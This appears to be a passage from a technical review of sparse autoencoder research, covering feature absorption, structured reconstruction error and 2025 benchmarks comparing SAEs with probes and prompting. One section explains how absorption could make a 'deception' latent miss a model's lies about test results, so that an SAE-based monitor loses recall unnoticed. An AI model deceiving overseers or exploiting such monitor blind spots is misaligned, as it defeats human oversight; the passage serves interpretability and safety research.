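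For each letter, the team picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's, and usually one or two latents stood out clearly. They scored each latent on precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases on which it fires), and combined the two into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On average, no SAE matched the probes. Letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many. Average F1 was best with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. But the best setting differed between letters, and a rare letter like Z did best in the sparsest SAEs, so no single setting would fix the problem for every letter.

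### A latent for S that misses "short"

One example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words beginning with S and has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fires on every S word except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "SHORT", fires there instead.

Latent 1085 supplies the missing first-letter information for "short". Its dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent does on S words. It therefore adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

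The team then tested whether the model used this component. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell, relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the S component of the "short" latent to identify the word's first letter.

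In this example the reconstruction still contains the letter, so splicing it into the model would not reveal the fault. The error is in a person's understanding of latent 6510. Absorption is also one possible reason that attempts to edit the model had mixed results. When the team switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another letter, the model changed its answer completely for some words and not at all for others.

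### Measuring the absorption rate

To count such cases across many SAEs, the team had to distinguish absorption from splitting. In one SAE they found a latent for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". They did not consider this split a problem because both latents were easy to identify. To find such splits, they used k-sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to k latents. For the letter L, a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each.

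They calculated the absorption rate for each letter as follows:

1. They started with the single best latent and added another as long as it raised F1 by more than 0.03. These were the letter's main latents.
2. They collected the tokens that the linear probe classified correctly but on which every main latent was silent. If there were more than 200, they sampled 200.
3. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much every latent contributed to the model's answer.
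4. They counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect was at least 1.0 larger than the next one.
5. They divided the number of absorptions by the number of tokens with that first letter that the probe had classified correctly.

For example, if the probe gets 500 S words right, the main latents miss 60 of those, and 40 of the 60 pass the test in step 4, the absorption rate is 40 out of 500, or 8%.

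The team chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, but said a wide range of values gave similar results. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases in which two latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

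The team therefore ran the test only on layers 0 to 17, using the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and found absorption in every SAE they tested. They plotted the rates but gave no overall percentage. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs, varied a lot between letters, and showed no clear pattern across layers. Such a study needed hundreds of SAEs of different widths and sparsities, and Gemma Scope, which included them, had been public for less than two months.

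### Why sparsity favours absorption

The word "short" always begins with S, so the specific feature implies the general one. Without absorption, an SAE needs two active latents to represent the word. If the "short" latent includes the S direction, the S latent can stay off and one active latent is enough.

The proof in the final version of *A is for Absorption* uses a general feature P and a specific feature C, each of strength 1 and at right angles to each other. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder and dictionary directions are

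- general latent: encoder P − δC, dictionary direction P
- specific latent: encoder C, dictionary direction C + δP

When only P is present, the general latent is 1 and the specific one is 0, so the reconstruction is exact. When both are present, the general latent is 1 − δ and the specific one is 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)P + (C + δP) = P + C

which is also exact, whatever the value of δ. The latents add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest at δ = 1, when the general latent is silent. Even a very small penalty favours full absorption, because the reconstruction loses nothing.

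In the proof, the specific latent's dictionary direction grows longer as δ rises, which most SAEs do not allow. With directions of length 1, the latents add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum also falls steadily as δ rises, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion still holds, though the reduction is smaller. The same reduction favoured combined latents in the argument about splitting.

The proof compares only SAEs of this form, but the team's toy models show that training can produce the same solution. They made four features in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The team then made one feature, present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature now fired only when the rarer feature was absent, and the direction of the rarer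 feature's latent combined both features. The two independent features were unaffected. A larger toy model with a TopK-style SAE gave the same result without an L1 penalty, because this kind of SAE limits how many latents can be active and absorption frees a place for another one.

Absorption does not require a perfect hierarchy. In the toy models, a weaker form still appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The team also found "partial absorption" when the strength of the general feature varied. The absorbing latent can only supply the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent sometimes fires weakly to make up the difference.

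These experiments came after absorption was named. The first version of *A is for Absorption* studied only Gemma Scope and called absorption "likely a logical consequence" of the sparsity loss. The abstract of the 2024 workshop version linked it to promoting sparsity when features occur together. The version presented as a talk at NeurIPS in 2025 makes the stronger claim about hierarchies mentioned earlier. The final text supports this claim with the proof and the toy models, and adds tests on SAEs that the team trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. By the grades used here, the follow-up post on toy models was the first to explain absorption.

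### What a monitor would miss

The first version already warned that absorption could make SAE latents unreliable for tracking bias or deceptive behaviour. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 messages from a model are deceptive, and a "deception" latent fires on 95 of them and on 5 honest messages. In a larger dictionary, a new latent for lies about test results fires on 25 of the deceptive messages in place of the "deception" latent.

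| | Deceptive messages caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before absorption | 95 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| After absorption | 70 | 5 | 93% | 70% |

People usually check a latent by reading the text on which it fires. That check would show little change in this latent, because 70 of its 75 firings are still correct and the messages it misses never appear in the sample. Of the 30 messages it misses, 25 are lies about test results, so the monitor now misses that kind of lie while still catching most others. An auditor who knew about the second latent could watch both, but would first have to find every latent that had absorbed part of the general one.

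### The Arabic and apostrophe latents of 2023

Bricken and colleagues saw more than one gap of this kind. Their main Arabic-script latent missed the prefix "al-", which another Arabic latent caught, and they wrote that rare gaps in a main latent's sensitivity "are often explained by the activity of another". They also measured sensitivity, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the main latent and a simple test for Arabic script over 40 million tokens. But they wanted to show that latents, unlike neurons, do not respond to unrelated things, and precision was the more important measure for that, as they noted. Absorption hardly changes precision, so their main test was unlikely to expose it.

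The "al-" case fits absorption well, because the prefix is a specific feature that implies a general one, Arabic script. Absorption doesn't explain every gap in this latent, though. When the tokenizer split an Arabic character into two tokens, the main latent fired only on the second and another latent fired on the first. Neither token is a special case of the other, so the two latents seem to simply cover different parts of the character.

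Several tests could settle the "al-" case. Training a probe for Arabic script would show whether the second latent's direction contains part of the probe's. Removing that part would show whether the model becomes worse at predicting Arabic text after "al-", as the test on "short" did for spelling. A third test is to check whether the main latent's encoder has a negative component for "al-", as the proof predicts. If the second latent also fires on much other Arabic text, it is more likely one of several latents that divide Arabic script among them.

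The answer could also depend on how common the exception is. Suppose a general latent has no false positives and catches 90% of cases, while a second latent catches the rest. Using both raises F1 from 0.947 to 1, which is more than the 2024 metric's threshold of 0.03, so this would count as a split. If the general latent catches 97%, the gain is only 0.015, and the missing cases could count as absorption. "Al-" is very common in Arabic, so it might well have counted as a split under this metric even if the cause was the same as for "short".

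The apostrophe latent looks more like splitting. Cunningham and colleagues reported that it fired only on apostrophes but not on all of them, and that two other latents covered contexts such as "they'll" and "don't". Removing the first latent mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. This suggests that the first latent covers apostrophes before an "s", as in "let's", and the other two cover apostrophes before other endings. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar case as splitting, in which commas, full stops and question marks each get a latent and no latent covers punctuation in general.

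The SAE's design is also evidence against absorption. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, and the post *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* found that tying the two removes absorption. If that result holds in real language models, the apostrophe latent could not easily have been absorbed. The remark about missed apostrophes also comes from the revised paper, so it may have been written after September 2023.

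### Repairs and their costs

Tied weights prevent absorption because it requires an encoder that differs from the decoder. To avoid activating on "short", the latent for words starting with S needs a negative "short" component in its encoder direction. With tied weights, its decoder direction has the same component, so the latent subtracts a little of "short" from the reconstruction of every other S word, which increases the error. However, an untied encoder also helps an SAE tell similar directions apart. Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance from tied weights on the residual stream, but some loss on MLP layers.

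Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, train several dictionaries at once. Each contains all the latents of the one before and has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The smallest has room only for general latents, so it might contain the S latent but not the "short" latent. Its squared error on "short" is then 1 if the S latent fires, because it misses only the specific feature, and 2 if the S latent doesn't fire, because it misses both. Absorption therefore adds 1 to this error. With dictionary directions of length 1, it saves only 0.59λ in the penalty, so it lowers the loss only if λ is above about 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, any λ above zero is enough.

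The small dictionary has its own problem, called feature hedging. Suppose the specific feature is present in one fifth of the cases in which the general feature is. If a small dictionary's only latent always returns the pure general direction, (1, 0), its average squared error is 0.2. If it returns (1, 0.2) instead, the error falls to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, so mixing a little of the specific feature into the general latent lowers the loss. When a larger dictionary in the same SAE also has to reconstruct the activations, the best mixture in this example falls from 0.2 to about 0.11, and the larger dictionary is left with a small error that an ordinary SAE would not have. Hedging occurs when there are too few latents for features that occur together, whereas absorption occurs when there are spare latents but training favours using few of them. Using small dictionaries to fix absorption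 therefore risks causing hedging instead.

Researchers were still proposing repairs in 2026. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts co-occurrence in the training text without changing the dictionary's structure. It reports consistently less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and better results on several other tests. This targets the cause identified in the toy models, but changing the surrounding text cannot break up some co-occurrence, since "short" begins with S wherever it appears. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead builds a hierarchy into the dictionary and tests it on the first-letter task.

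Researchers have also changed how they measure absorption. The appendix to *A is for Absorption* suggested replacing the slow test of removing latents with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. If the activations contain 10 units of "starts with S" and the "short" latent supplies 6, its share is 60%. This calculation works at every layer but, unlike the removal test, doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar measure, extends the test from letters to families of concepts, and requires a share of at least 40% for full absorption. Absorption rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

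Even the word has begun to shift. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the collapse of a general concept and its specific cases, such as fruit and apples, bananas and pears, into one shared direction. They derive the sparsity penalty above which this is cheaper than a latent for each case:

λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of specific features present together, and α is the size of what the shared direction leaves out for each. The penalty is a fixed amount, λ, for every active latent. The penalty and error add up to λk with separate latents and λ + α²k with a single shared latent, and the formula gives the λ at which these totals are equal. With k = 3 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. On artificial data, the formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. But in this form of absorption the specific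 latents disappear and the general one survives, so a low rate by this definition would not show that a latent for S fires on "short".

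## When was the remaining error found to have structure?

The first evidence appears to be Wes Gurnee's forum post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, published on 29 March 2024. It showed that SAE errors changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Cunningham and colleagues had concluded in 2023 that their dictionaries missed some of the information in a layer, but the missing part could have been noise. In June 2024 Gao and colleagues raised a different worry, that part of the error might remain however large the dictionary became. That October, Engels, Smith and Tegmark found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the error was predictable.

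### Two errors of the same size

Gurnee tested Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens. He replaced the model's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, one layer at a time, and recorded how the model's predictions changed. He then replaced each activation vector x with a random point as far from x as its reconstruction x̂ was. If an SAE's error behaved like random noise, the two replacements should change the predictions by about the same amount.

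He measured the change in predictions by the KL divergence, which is the sum over all possible next tokens of

p ln(p/q)

where p is the token's original probability and q its probability after the replacement. If a model gives two tokens 80% and 20%, and the replacement changes this to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is about 0.09. Loss would miss a replacement that kept the probability of the actual next token the same but scrambled all the others. One commenter doubted that an SAE should have to preserve the probabilities of wrong tokens, since some of those differences may be noise that nobody needs to explain.

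In the residual stream, reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer, and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs trained on attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Shrinkage was an obvious possible cause. Gurnee shortened the original activations to the length of their reconstructions without changing their direction, and the predictions hardly changed. When he stretched the reconstructions to the original length, they did slightly more damage than before. The damage therefore came from the direction of the reconstructions, which rules out uniform shrinkage as the cause but not uneven shrinkage. A commenter who had proposed a repair for shrinkage pointed out that this control was not quite the same as the repair, and Gurnee agreed that latents might shrink by different proportions. For example, if features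 of strength 2 and 1 come out as 1.5 and 0.5, stretching the result to its original length gives about 2.1 and 0.7, so its direction is still wrong.

Errors might also have built up over a passage, because SAE errors at neighbouring tokens can resemble each other, while random errors tend to cancel. To check this, he replaced the activations at a single token in each of 16,000 passages. The SAE's reconstruction still changed the prediction at that token more than twice as much as a random point did.

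The damage varied a lot from token to token. He compared individual reconstructions at layer 6 with 500 random points each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between reconstruction and random damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, but the gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

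### Is random noise a fair comparison?

Gurnee himself suspected that it might not be. He imagined activations with 1,000 dimensions, of which the model uses only 500. A random error would spread over all 1,000, so on average half its squared length would fall in dimensions the model ignores, and its effective length would be about 71% of its actual length. An SAE's error, however, might lie almost entirely in the dimensions the model uses. Several commenters also thought this was the most likely explanation.

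Another commenter read the result as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. The commenter argued that in superposition, later layers must filter out weak signals along each feature direction, because these are usually leakage from other features. A random error adds a little to every direction, so the later layers can filter it out. If an SAE has the right directions but gets a latent's strength wrong, the whole error falls on one feature and isn't filtered out. Gurnee liked the argument but thought the truth was more complicated, since the argument predicts that nearly every reconstruction should do more damage than the random points.

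The comments also include a partial replication on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. In GPT-2's first attention layer, the commenter found that random changes did a lot of damage, unlike in Gurnee's results. The commenter had used larger random changes and thought both results were probably correct. The replication did not cover the residual stream, where the gap had been largest.

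Researchers then looked for a more realistic kind of noise. In July 2024, Heimersheim (2024), in *[Interim research report] Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reported early experiments on how GPT-2 responds to changes in different directions. His noise had the same average and the same pattern of variation as real activations, but he applied it by moving from the original activation x towards a random one, t. This gives

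x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt

so the change also weakens everything the original activation contained. That does more damage than adding something unrelated to x, which makes the comparison too kind to SAEs.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, corrected this by adding the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. They used both real activations and random ones that matched the real pattern of variation. They confirmed that SAE errors did much more damage than uniform random noise. Compared with the new baselines, SAE errors generally did similar damage, and nearly the same at layer 6, though the gap varied considerably at other layers. In the paper's 2024 forum version, Lee left open whether this variation came from the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves. Engels and colleagues later wrote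 that the effect disappears with a baseline of this kind, a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim reported.

The reconstructions still change the model's predictions as much as first reported, but adding a typical difference between two activations, scaled to the same length as the SAE error, changes them just as much. "Pathological" therefore looks too strong, at least for GPT-2 small. SAE errors do still differ from uniform noise, probably because they fall mostly along directions in which the model's activations vary.

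### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Gao and colleagues had meanwhile found a different kind of regularity. As Engels and colleagues describe it, the reconstruction error for dictionaries of n latents was best fitted by a curve of the form

error = c + a/nᵇ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, so the error approaches the constant c but never falls below it. With invented numbers, if c is 0.10 and the second term starts at 0.20 and halves with every tenfold increase in latents, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.20, 0.15 and then 0.125. Gao and colleagues speculated that activations might contain something denser than ordinary features, such as Gaussian noise. A few active latents can't reproduce noise that varies in every direction at once.

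The phrase "dark matter" seems to come from the following month, when Chris Olah used it in a different sense in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024. The team had recently trained an SAE that resolved 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least 100 times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the training text.

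He thought these rare features might be the vast majority, though less important because they are uncommon. He also thought some might be effectively impossible to extract without a breakthrough. He compared them to dark matter in the term's original astronomical sense of matter that nobody could observe directly but whose influence was visible. The note contains no measurement of the missing features. The estimate also assumes that a model has a separate feature for each coffee shop it knows, but it might instead combine features for coffee, a street and a name. The same uncertainty makes feature splitting hard to interpret.

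Engels and colleagues used "dark matter" for the variation in activations that an SAE fails to explain. This variation can be small even when nearly all the model's features are missing from the SAE's dictionary. Suppose a model has a billion undiscovered features, each present on one token in 10 billion. On average, only 0.1 of them would be present at a token, while a typical SAE uses dozens of latents there, so missing them would hardly add to the error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported a milder version of this mismatch on artificial data. Three of the four SAE designs it tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

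### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues examined 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, most of them from Gemma Scope. The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. The figures here come from a revised text, so some may date from after October 2024.

For each SAE, they fitted a single matrix B on 150,000 tokens to make Bx as close as possible to the error e = x − x̂, then tested it on another 97,000 tokens. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the error that B predicts on the new tokens.

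A high score could mean that the SAE has no latents for some of the model's features. Suppose a model has three features at right angles and the SAE has latents for only the first two. When x = (2, 1, 3), the error is (0, 0, 3). A matrix that copies the third number and sets the others to zero predicts this error perfectly for every input. If the SAE also gets the first feature's strength wrong by an amount that depends on which other latents are active, no fixed matrix can fully predict that part of the error. Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the rest of e the nonlinear error.

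The matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation, depending on the SAE, which the abstract rounds to about half. A score can be high because the SAE reconstructs little of the activation. An SAE that returned zeros for every input, for example, would leave the whole activation as its error and score 100%. Scores fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active, which fits the idea that the linear error consists largely of features the SAE has not learned.

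Shrinkage could also have produced a high score, because an SAE that returned 0.9x for every activation x would leave an error of 0.1x. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% too short. But if the matrices were only correcting this, the predicted errors would point in the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the actual similarity was about 0.5.

The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the numbers in the activation x predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as over 90%. The prediction was less accurate in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length, the number of active latents or the model's loss on the token, did significantly worse.

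Missing features would also explain this result. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features that are at right angles and always have strengths 2 and 3 when they occur. If both are present, the squared length of the error is 4 + 9 = 13. A weighted sum of the strengths, with weights 2 and 3, also gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. If only the first is present, both calculations give 4. The match is only approximate when strengths vary or the features overlap, but real features may come close enough for the prediction to work.

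### What larger dictionaries leave behind

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes on the same tokens. They multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by one fixed number to predict a larger SAE's error. The predictions were good, although they became less accurate as the size difference grew. Larger SAEs therefore had high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. A researcher could use this to predict where a large SAE will fail before training it.

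In two middle layers, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues assumed that this would continue and extrapolated to larger dictionaries than anyone had trained. They projected that the total error would level off somewhat above the nonlinear error, so even a very large dictionary would leave some error of both kinds.

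The evidence for a fixed floor is weaker at the other layers examined, where the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. At a fixed dictionary size, the error also fell when more latents could be active. Increasing dictionary size alone may not remove the error at a given level of sparsity, but the floor itself is an extrapolation.

To explain the pattern, they divided the error into three parts:

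e = missing features + dense part + introduced error

The dense part is anything in the activations that a few directions can't represent. The introduced error arises when the SAE gives the features it has learned slightly wrong directions or strengths. They proposed that the linear error is mostly missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced. On this view, the SAE itself creates much of the error that larger dictionaries fail to remove.

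They tested the method by treating an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, because they knew exactly which directions the reconstructions contained. They passed them through the SAE again and added noise to imitate either the dense part or the introduced error. The estimates correlated with the amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. The method failed on artificial activations made from random directions. They did not find this very surprising, because Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, had to match both the sparsity of real latents and the similarities between them to imitate their effects on the model.

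Superposition blurs the split between linear and nonlinear error, because a fixed matrix can't isolate a missing feature that overlaps with others, and part of that feature ends up in the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinear error is therefore only an upper limit on the error the SAE introduced. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which two sparse features share a single dimension. Any linear method then leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a ReLU decoder can recover both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough. Some "nonlinear" error may therefore consist of ordinary features that a better SAE could learn.

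Other tests showed modest differences between the two kinds of error. New SAEs trained on the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error. The latents from the linear error were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both kinds raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error was not especially harmful.

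Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed but replaced the encoder with a search method called gradient pursuit, which chose as many latents for each input as the encoder had. This lowered the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the SAE really does introduce much of the nonlinear error, the dictionary directions are a more likely source than the encoder. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model worked somewhat better, predicting 4–14% of the nonlinear error.

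In August 2025, *Resurrecting the Salmon* applied the same split to SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This supports the view that the linear error consists largely of features that a general dictionary is too small to include, since an SAE with a narrower subject has fewer features to learn. It also suggests that training on one kind of text can reduce the linear error without a larger dictionary, though the resulting SAE covers only that kind of text.

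## What did the tests of 2025 show that earlier reports had not?

Early in 2025, three groups tested whether SAEs did practical jobs better than simpler methods, and mostly found that they didn't. The jobs were steering what a model writes, detecting concepts in text and recognising harmful requests. The comparison with strong alternatives was new, and in two of the studies it covered more than a hundred cases. None of the groups found a fault beyond the five already reported, and only one, at Google DeepMind, linked its result to one of those five by experiment. Another paper found that a network with random weights can yield latents that look about as interpretable as those of a trained model.

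### A faulty dictionary and a failed task

All five faults are defects of the dictionary or its reconstructions, and researchers find them by comparing an SAE with the model's activations or with another SAE. A task tests whether people get better results with the SAE than without it. An SAE can pass despite its faults, because a person who wants to find Arabic text needs only one good latent, even if half the others are dead. If a simpler method already does the job perfectly, even an SAE with none of these faults can fail.

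The method that needs less compute is often a linear probe, which can use any direction in the activations. An SAE probe is a classifier that uses only a few of the SAE's latents. The SAE computes those latents from the same activations in one simple step, so an SAE probe can do little that a linear probe can't.

SAEs might still help when the training data are poor. Suppose there are only 20 training texts, and all the ones about politics happen to end in a full stop. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights and may learn to detect the full stop instead of the topic. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents, one of them for politics, would be less likely to make this mistake. Both groups that tested SAE probes in 2025 expected an advantage of this kind.

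### Tests before 2025

In March 2024 a researcher posted a test on OthelloGPT, a small language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the current player's piece or hold the opponent's, which makes 192 possible facts about the board. Linear probes on the model's activations detected 180 of them with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In an SAE with 1,024 latents, individual latents met the same 0.9 standard for only 9 of the 180, all of them facts about a square being empty.

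Other researchers took the result seriously but mostly discussed how to fix the SAE. They objected that this copy of OthelloGPT got 5% of its moves wrong, compared with 0.01% for the original, and that the SAE had tied weights and too little training data. With untied weights and earlier layers, the count rose to 33. The weak model was probably not the main cause, because another team had already trained SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and got similar results.

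Some commenters doubted that the SAE should have found individual squares, because the model's task ultimately depends on which moves are legal and a sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations of squares. The author replied that this was exactly the concern, since a model could contain a description of the board that people understand, and an SAE could find interpretable latents that don't match it. After criticism, the author softened the post's main claims and hoped nobody would conclude that SAEs should be abandoned.

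*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* later used an easier test. It pointed out that the earlier test had required a single latent with high precision and recall for each square, and instead measured whether an SAE could reconstruct the whole board. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reported that SAEs gave more robust insights into OthelloGPT than linear probes, which mainly detected what was useful for classification.

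Before 2025, SAEs had rarely been tested on practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that they knew of only two earlier negative results. Chaudhary and Geiger had found that SAE latents separated geographic facts less well than the model's own neurons did. Farrell and colleagues had found SAEs less effective than other methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons. SAEs had also had a few successes, such as removing bias from a classifier, but each came from a single example, and some had weak comparisons.

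### Interpretable latents from random weights

Much of the evidence for SAEs came from automated interpretability scores. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes an explanation of when it fires. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent fires in other passages, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. In a version called fuzzing, the model instead reads passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the latent fires on those tokens.

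If these scores measure what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked this in 2023 with a one-layer model whose weights were random. The random model's latents mostly responded to single tokens, and the group judged the trained model's latents to be richer. The scores also distinguished the two models.

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues posted a broader check, now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the automated interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

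Both results can hold, partly because a latent that fires only on "the" is easy to explain whether or not the network has learned anything. A random network can produce such latents because it still turns each token into a consistent pattern. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is also a sum of a few directions. The control breaks this consistency, so its latents have nothing stable to respond to.

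Heap and colleagues found a clear gap between trained and random versions of the smallest models, but a narrower one in larger models. A check on a one-layer model would therefore be more likely to show a difference. They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. That difference agrees with what Bricken and colleagues saw, but the interpretability scores did not reveal it.

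*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites the paper under its original title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The revised text is more cautious and claims only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. It also cites a 2024 study of chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. The fault is in the score, so a better dictionary would not necessarily fix it.

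### Steering and detecting concepts

Also in January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with a range of other methods on two Gemma 2 models. It used two layers of each model and sampled 500 concepts for each layer from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in another sense.

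The steering test added a concept's direction to the activations while the model answered an instruction. A language model then scored the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 would give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and any zero would make the overall score zero.

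| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in plain words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which trains one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
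| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows show that labels caused much of the failure at detection. When the team chose a latent using the training examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a much better latent than the one whose label matched. But detection was fairly easy, since counting words alone scored 0.914.

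Choosing latents this way did not help with steering. A direction that detects a concept isn't necessarily good at producing it, as the linear probe's low steering score also shows. SAEs steered better than probes, but much worse than prompting.

Wu and colleagues blamed part of the poor performance on the automatic labels, which often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The detection scores support this, but poor labels cannot explain why choosing better latents did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues did not blame any of the five faults.

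### Probes on 113 datasets

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues posted a study for which they collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They tested probes mainly on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on them. They compared this classifier with five standard methods that used the model's activations directly.

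With many SAEs and settings to try, one will probably beat the standard methods on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the team added SAE probes to the standard methods, chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, and only then looked at the test score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

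The team then tested conditions that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or mislabelled up to half the examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. When the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes.

One of these tests was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Removing latents that looked irrelevant helped the probes a little on some tasks, but not nearly enough to close the gap. This suggests the relevant latents were too narrow. If another latent fired on the French phrase, the cause could be feature splitting, but the experiment does not show whether one did.

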